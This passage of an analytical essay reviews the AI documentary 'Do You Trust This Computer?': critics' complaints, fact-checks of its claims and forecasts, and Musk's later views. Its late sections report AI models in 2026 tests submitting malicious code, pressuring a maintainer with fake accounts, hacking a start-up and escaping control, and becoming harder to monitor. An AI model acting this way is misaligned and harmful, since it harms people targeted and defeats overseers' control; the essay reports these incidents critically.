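The miTech-update reviewer was most frustrated that Paine left out the work of researchers such as Kate Crawford and Joy Buolamwini, who were studying how biased data affects the software that courts and employers use. One of Google's comment filters had given the sentence "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity rating of 87 percent. The reviewer compared Paine to someone who ends a documentary on city violence by telling viewers to forget about muggings because a neighbour might be building a nuclear bomb.

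Nobody in the film's dialogue list mentions sentencing or hiring software, although ProPublica had reported in 2016 that a program American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. The film does cover other present harms. It discusses Facebook at length and includes Kosinski's warning that software able to infer religion, politics or sexual orientation from a photograph could lead to deaths in repressive countries.

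The more serious charge is that frightening stories about the future make people care less about what AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

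The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment. One result in the second experiment suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

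This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people can only worry so much and worrying about extinction leaves no room for other concerns, but it is weaker evidence about Paine's film. Participants read five headlines in a few minutes and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas the film is much longer, has a soundtrack and mixes both kinds of risk. Participants in 2024 had also lived with ChatGPT for more than a year, so they already had views about present harms that viewers in 2018 may have lacked.

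The experiments also leave out editors, funders and legislators, whose time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and sets Hoes and Gilardi's result beside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought superintelligence stories get attention because they are vivid and easy to tell, which doesn't show that superintelligence is the greatest risk. A film-maker with limited time is also tempted to favour such stories, and Paine's omissions suggest that he did.

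### Terminator clips and loud music

Many critics objected more to how the film looks and sounds than to what it claims. The Critical Movie Critics' *Movie Review* complains of naggingly loud music under two-thirds of the film and concludes that the melodrama weakens the message. Anderson, in *Parents' Guide to Do You Trust This Computer?*, notes that the picture twitches and glitches to make the machines seem scarier. The dialogue list shows how deliberate this was, with notes on the images that include "Scary drones", "Boston Dynamics' scary robots" and, shortly before Kurzweil talks about God, "Beat for dramatic purposes".

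Reviewers also complained that the film was shallow. The Los Angeles Times' *'Do You Trust This Computer?' lays out a scary case* describes it as "breezy to a fault", with articulate speakers who have no time to go beyond the basics. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, "Do You Trust This Computer?"* found nothing in it that readers couldn't get from the Sunday papers. This matters to the charge of alarmism because a soundbite gives a conclusion without the reasons for it. Musk's claim about DeepMind taking over Google's systems, for example, takes seconds to make, and viewers have no way to judge it.

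Paine anticipated some of this by including Nolan's complaint that Hollywood had cried wolf too often. The miTech-update reviewer replies that Paine then starts shouting "wolf" himself, which seems fair. If killer-robot films taught people to treat the subject as fantasy, showing more clips from them is an odd way to change their minds. Nonfics offers the best defence, that the clips show viewers where their disbelief comes from before the experts try to correct it. That justifies the clips in the opening, but it doesn't explain why Paine keeps returning to *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* after making the point.

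Some viewers were persuaded anyway. Farnor (2018), in *VOD film review*, scored his fear at five before the film and seven afterwards, and found the experts compelling despite the *Terminator 2* opening. A warning can reasonably frighten people, but they also need something to do about it. In its otherwise favourable *Documentary Review* (2018), Roger's Movie Nation regrets that the film lacks the "action" step that ends a persuasive speech.

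Later research suggests that this weakened the film's effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how they are involved. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. On that evidence, Paine's scenes about drivers and radiologists were probably better at moving an audience than his ending.

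Nolan's diagnosis is out of date, because the public is now paying attention. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which most Americans were worried about that outcome. ChatGPT probably contributed far more to this attention than any documentary did.

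### The questions Paine didn't ask

Vice's *'Do You Trust This Computer' Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing About AI* makes the opposite complaint, that Paine was too gentle with the people building the technology. Paine shows Rana el Kaliouby teaching first graders how her company's software reads their smiles and frowns, but doesn't mention that the company, Affectiva, was developing it to help advertisers sell things. Sean Gourley predicts that AI will displace workers, but Paine never asks about Gourley's company, Primer, whose first customers included Walmart and the CIA's investment arm.

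The critic's broader complaint was that these people talk about the future as if they had no part in it. They say what will happen, and Paine doesn't ask them why it must happen. The dialogue list has many examples. In the opening minutes, a voice says change is coming and nobody can stop it. Nolan compares technology to the weather. Eric Horvitz predicts machines beyond human control, wonders whether to worry, and answers, "I'm not sure it's going to help."

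The film does include some calls for action. Russell tells a private dinner that AI is heading off a cliff and "we need to change the direction", and the film covers the 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. But Nonfics points out that the letter comes in the middle, where viewers can easily conclude that a ban is a lost cause. The Vice critic also wonders why Paine, who ends the film with a caption about the lack of regulation, never asked the industry leaders he interviewed how regulation might work.

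This complaint is the most damaging because it applies even if Musk is completely right. A warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. If AI might escape control, the executives and engineers in the film were better placed than the audience to prevent that, and Paine should have pressed them harder. Musk would have been a good person to start with, since he had helped found one of the laboratories in the race he was describing.

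### Musk's interest in the remedy

Musk had also founded Neuralink, whose business was the film's main remedy, merging with AI. The miTech-update reviewer saw nothing wrong with Musk promoting a film that suited his theories and his finances, but thought it suggested some bias. Zilis, who also argues for merging, had worked at Neuralink since 2017.

Musk's commercial interest in Neuralink is a reason to check what he says, but it doesn't refute him, just as Google's commercial interest in calm doesn't refute Schmidt. Checking matters most where viewers have only Musk's word, as with his figure of "five years", for which he gives no grounds. The premises of the immortal dictator argument are stated openly, so anyone can test them without trusting him.

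Musk also had competing interests, since he was asking for a federal AI regulator while running a car company that depended on AI. His conflict of interest is sharpest over the remedy, because a viewer could accept the whole warning and still doubt that brain implants are the answer. Paine presents no alternative in comparable detail, so Musk's proposal looks like the natural conclusion.

### The AI Doc

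Eight years later, critics made similar complaints about *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), which Daniel Roher co-directed. RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* opens with a line from the film in which the technology critic Tristan Harris says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, Pulliam-Moore (2026) faulted the film for "too much access and not enough thought", which is similar to what Vice's critic had said about Paine.

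Roher's film set out to include people who disagree about the danger, which Paine's mostly did not, and it was criticized for that too. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, objected to giving Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is prominent for predicting AI doom, equal standing with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She accurately describes Yudkowsky as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction, but that is an attack on his credentials, like Schmidt's on Musk, and does not address his argument.

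## How the film's claims and forecasts have held up

The film's tone is partly a matter of taste, but anyone can check its statements in The Film Collaborative's dialogue list. The speakers exaggerated most when they described what AI could already do in 2018. AI can now do some of what they claimed, so the film looks better informed than it was at the time.

### Atari, Google's servers and a $500 fighter pilot

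Musk says that DeepMind's system "can win at any game" and "can already beat all the original Atari games". Neither claim was true. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described the system in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Their program received only the screen image and the score, and learned by trial and error which actions earned points. They compared it on 49 games with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and the tester scores 100 percent, the program got above 75 percent on 29 games. It did badly at games that require long-range planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

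Russell's comparison with a baby who masters 40 games by the afternoon of its first day is also misleading. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, each on about 38 days' worth of play.

By 2019 the best programs beat the human score on 51 or 52 games out of a larger set of 57, but often learned nothing useful on the rest. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Agent57* that some games require hundreds of moves before a player scores a point, so a program that learns from points has nothing to learn from. In *Skiing*, the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run. Their program earned an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and adjusted how much it explored and how far ahead it looked. It was the first to beat the human score on all 57 games, so Musk's Atari claim was about two years early. However, Fan (2021) argues in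 *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* that the human scores were too low and that programs should have to beat world records.

Musk's claim that DeepMind's AI could take over Google's systems depends on the AI having "administrator-level access to Google's servers" to save energy. Evans and Gao (2016) report in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that DeepMind trained neural networks on temperatures, pump speeds and other sensor readings to predict energy use and recommend better settings.

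*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it sent instructions to the data centre, where a local system checked them against its own safety limits. Operators could switch the AI off at any time. The paper's performance graph starts in September 2017, so Musk was probably right that an AI was already running part of the data centres. But a program that controls pumps and chillers doesn't need access to the servers or to anyone's data. Both accounts come from DeepMind, which had an interest in reassuring people, but neither describes a job that would need the access Musk alleged.

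Other speakers stretched the facts in similar ways. Sean Gourley says a $500 AI "is beating the best human pilots", but the program, ALPHA, had beaten a retired Air Force colonel in a flight simulator. Tim Urban says the 2016 American election involved "lots of AI, producing lots of fake news". People wrote the false stories that year, and algorithms helped spread them.

### Cambridge Analytica

The film came out a few weeks after newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. In a hedged claim, Nolan links the firm to Brexit and Trump's election and credits its software to a Stanford professor. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, investigated for three years. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) found that the firm played no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond early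 enquiries about data from UKIP, an anti-EU party. The firm's Facebook data covered registered American voters, so it could not have used that data to target British voters.

The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge, not from a Stanford professor. About 300,000 people took Kogan's personality quiz, which also collected information about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

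The link to Trump's election is harder to settle. The ICO suspected that some of the data had played a part in the 2016 campaign but could not determine which data or how. It was unimpressed by the firm's technology, which was mostly free, widely available software. The firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the original sample, and some of its staff doubted its claims. In its marketing, the firm claimed to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, close to the figure its chief executive gives in the film. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. One of the firm's larger datasets had about 3,000 data points on 100 million people, and others had 50 or 500.

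Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that many news reports treated the letter as clearing everyone involved. The ICO had fined Facebook £500,000 and the Vote Leave campaign £40,000, and did not try to measure whether targeted advertising changed anyone's vote. Nolan hedges enough to avoid stating a falsehood about Brexit. But Paine plays the allegation alongside news footage of the campaign, and nobody in the film gives viewers a reason to doubt it.

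### Forecasts that have come due

| Forecast in the film | Due, counting from the release | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: "We have five years" | April 2023 | Wrong if he meant superintelligence |
| Musk: superintelligence in his lifetime | No date | Open |
| Ferrucci: a machine that learns to understand | 2021 to 2023 | Roughly right, judging by behaviour |
| Barrat: four million drivers "unemployed soon" | No date | Wrong so far |
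| Ng: 40 years of reading scans "could be a challenge" | Late 2050s | Open |

Musk's "five years" is hard to judge because he doesn't say what will happen by then. He speaks just after Tegmark's remark about safety work taking 20 years, so he may have meant that people had only five years to do it. But his next sentence is about when superintelligence will arrive, so he may have been predicting that instead. Nobody had built a superintelligence by April 2023. The safety work wasn't finished either, though nobody knows whether that makes it too late. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

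David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion Watson, came closer. He expected a system within three to five years that could teach itself "how to build understanding". ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. People still argue about whether such systems understand anything the way humans do, but the systems do many things that seemed to require understanding in 2018, so his timing was about right. Ferrucci also complained that language AI only looked at "how the words appear in the context of other words". He seems to have underrated that method, since engineers built these systems by applying it with far larger networks.

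Barrat's prediction about drivers has not come true so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, up from about 2 million in 2018, and in 2025 it projected further growth over the following decade. Driverless taxis did become a business. Waymo, Google's sister company, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025, though only in a handful of cities. Barrat's figure of seven million data-entry workers is hard to explain, since the bureau's category for that job contained only about 200,000 people.

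Ng was more careful, saying only that new graduates might struggle to spend 40 years "just reading images". Demand for radiologists has risen since then. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that average pay had risen 48 percent in ten years, to $520,000. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals may order more scans as scans become quicker to read. These figures don't contradict Ng, who was talking about people who only read images.

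### What AI can do in December 2026

Some of the film's more sceptical remarks have held up less well than its warnings. John Markoff, then a technology reporter, says that progress over the previous few years "has all been in pattern recognition". That was a fair description in 2018, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though a mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes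 the result.

Ng's 2015 comparison of evil AI to overpopulation on Mars is also out of date, because laboratories now have to deal with systems that do harmful things nobody wanted. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

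That same month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

These incidents support Musk's anthill comparison, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could rule. To rule, an AI would have to keep running even when people wanted to switch it off, and it would need control of police, armies and supplies. Anthropic was still able to cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites.

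Solving famous problems in mathematics doesn't show that an AI could govern a country. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and find out which work, but nobody can check a plan for governing a country this way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Models still make mistakes on easy questions too. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered at least 96 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right consistently.

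But AI systems that misbehave may be getting harder to catch. The UK institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which removes one of the main ways to see what they are doing.

### "Almost no regulations"

The closing caption was roughly right about laws written specifically for AI in 2018. Kaplan goes further in the film and says there is "no legal requirement" for how companies use personal data. That was wrong in Europe, though American law was much patchier. The European Union had regulated data protection since 1995, and its stricter General Data Protection Regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018, between the film's online release and its theatrical cut.

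The caption would be false today. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

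The American laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. None of the three laws requires a licence to build a superintelligence, so they fall well short of the aviation-style regulator Musk wanted. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough for the law to cover. In October 2026 Congress was still considering rival bills.

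### Musk after the film

In March 2023, as his five years ran out, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month. Fortune (2024) reported that by October 2024 he was raising billions of dollars for xAI while saying there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". When he launched xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it the smartest AI in the world and said he found the experience somewhat unnerving, according to Fortune (2025).

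Musk's dates for superhuman AI keep moving. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and smarter than every human on Earth within five years. Fortune (2024) noted that his forecasts are often premature. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that people were unlikely to be in control in ten. If both forecasts refer to the same milestone, he moved it from 2029 to 2031 in little more than two years. Royle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind also considers the odds of extinction "not zero", but disagrees with Musk's predictions and says nobody knows what will happen.

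Musk has become vaguer about the risk. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the Economist interview, Beddoes twice reminds him of his 10 to 20 percent estimate. He says only that the risk is "not zero" and that his philosophy is now "let's enjoy the ride". Axios reports estimates at least as high as his old one from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20 percent) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (25 percent).

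Musk's account also no longer includes the dictator. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026, he said a superintelligence might have little interest in controlling people, just as people seldom interfere with chimpanzees in a forest, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). He still expects people to lose control, but now seems to expect neglect instead of tyranny. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since chimpanzees are endangered, partly because people clear their forests for other purposes, much as the road builders flatten the anthill.

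His remedy has changed too. He had proposed merging with AI, but he told Isaacson that developers should make it truthful and curious so that it would find humanity worth preserving. But an AI could be curious about people and still harm them, just as scientists experiment on animals that interest them. He also worried that an AI trained on too many stories about machines destroying humanity might absorb their hostility, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). If so, the film he paid to distribute could contribute to that hostility.

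Critics accuse Musk of inconsistency. *Ashley St Clair and Alex Gibney on AI* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), an Associated Press report, calls his views on AI "somewhat paradoxical and shifting". In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) could not make sense of Musk's reason for needing to build powerful AI before others do.

Musk's defence is that he held back for years, could not stop the industry, and decided he could do more good by taking part than by watching. He told Beddoes the choice was to "be sad about it or join the club". Someone can believe a technology is dangerous and still build it, provided that joining the race doesn't speed it up much and that their version is safer than the alternatives. Musk's own history counts against the first condition, because he says he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and that this unintentionally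 accelerated AI.

The record on safety is no better. In July 2025, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok posted antisemitic messages praising Hitler, much as Microsoft's Tay does in Paine's film. Ashley St Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in 2026, alleging that Grok had let users generate sexually exploitative images of her. Musk also told Beddoes that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely outcome is abundance. This defence differs from saying nobody can stop AI, and it is hard to reconcile with his 2018 warning.

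Musk still worries about who controls powerful technology when he might lose control of it himself. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, he said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" of the company's humanoid Optimus robots unless he had at least a strong influence over it, because he feared shareholders might oust him after he had built it. Tesla designs the robots for factory and household work, and Musk said he was asking for influence rather than control. But he was arguing, as he had in the 2017 talks at OpenAI, that a powerful technology would be safer if he had a strong say over it. Two weeks after the call, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could raise his stake in the company to about 25 percent.
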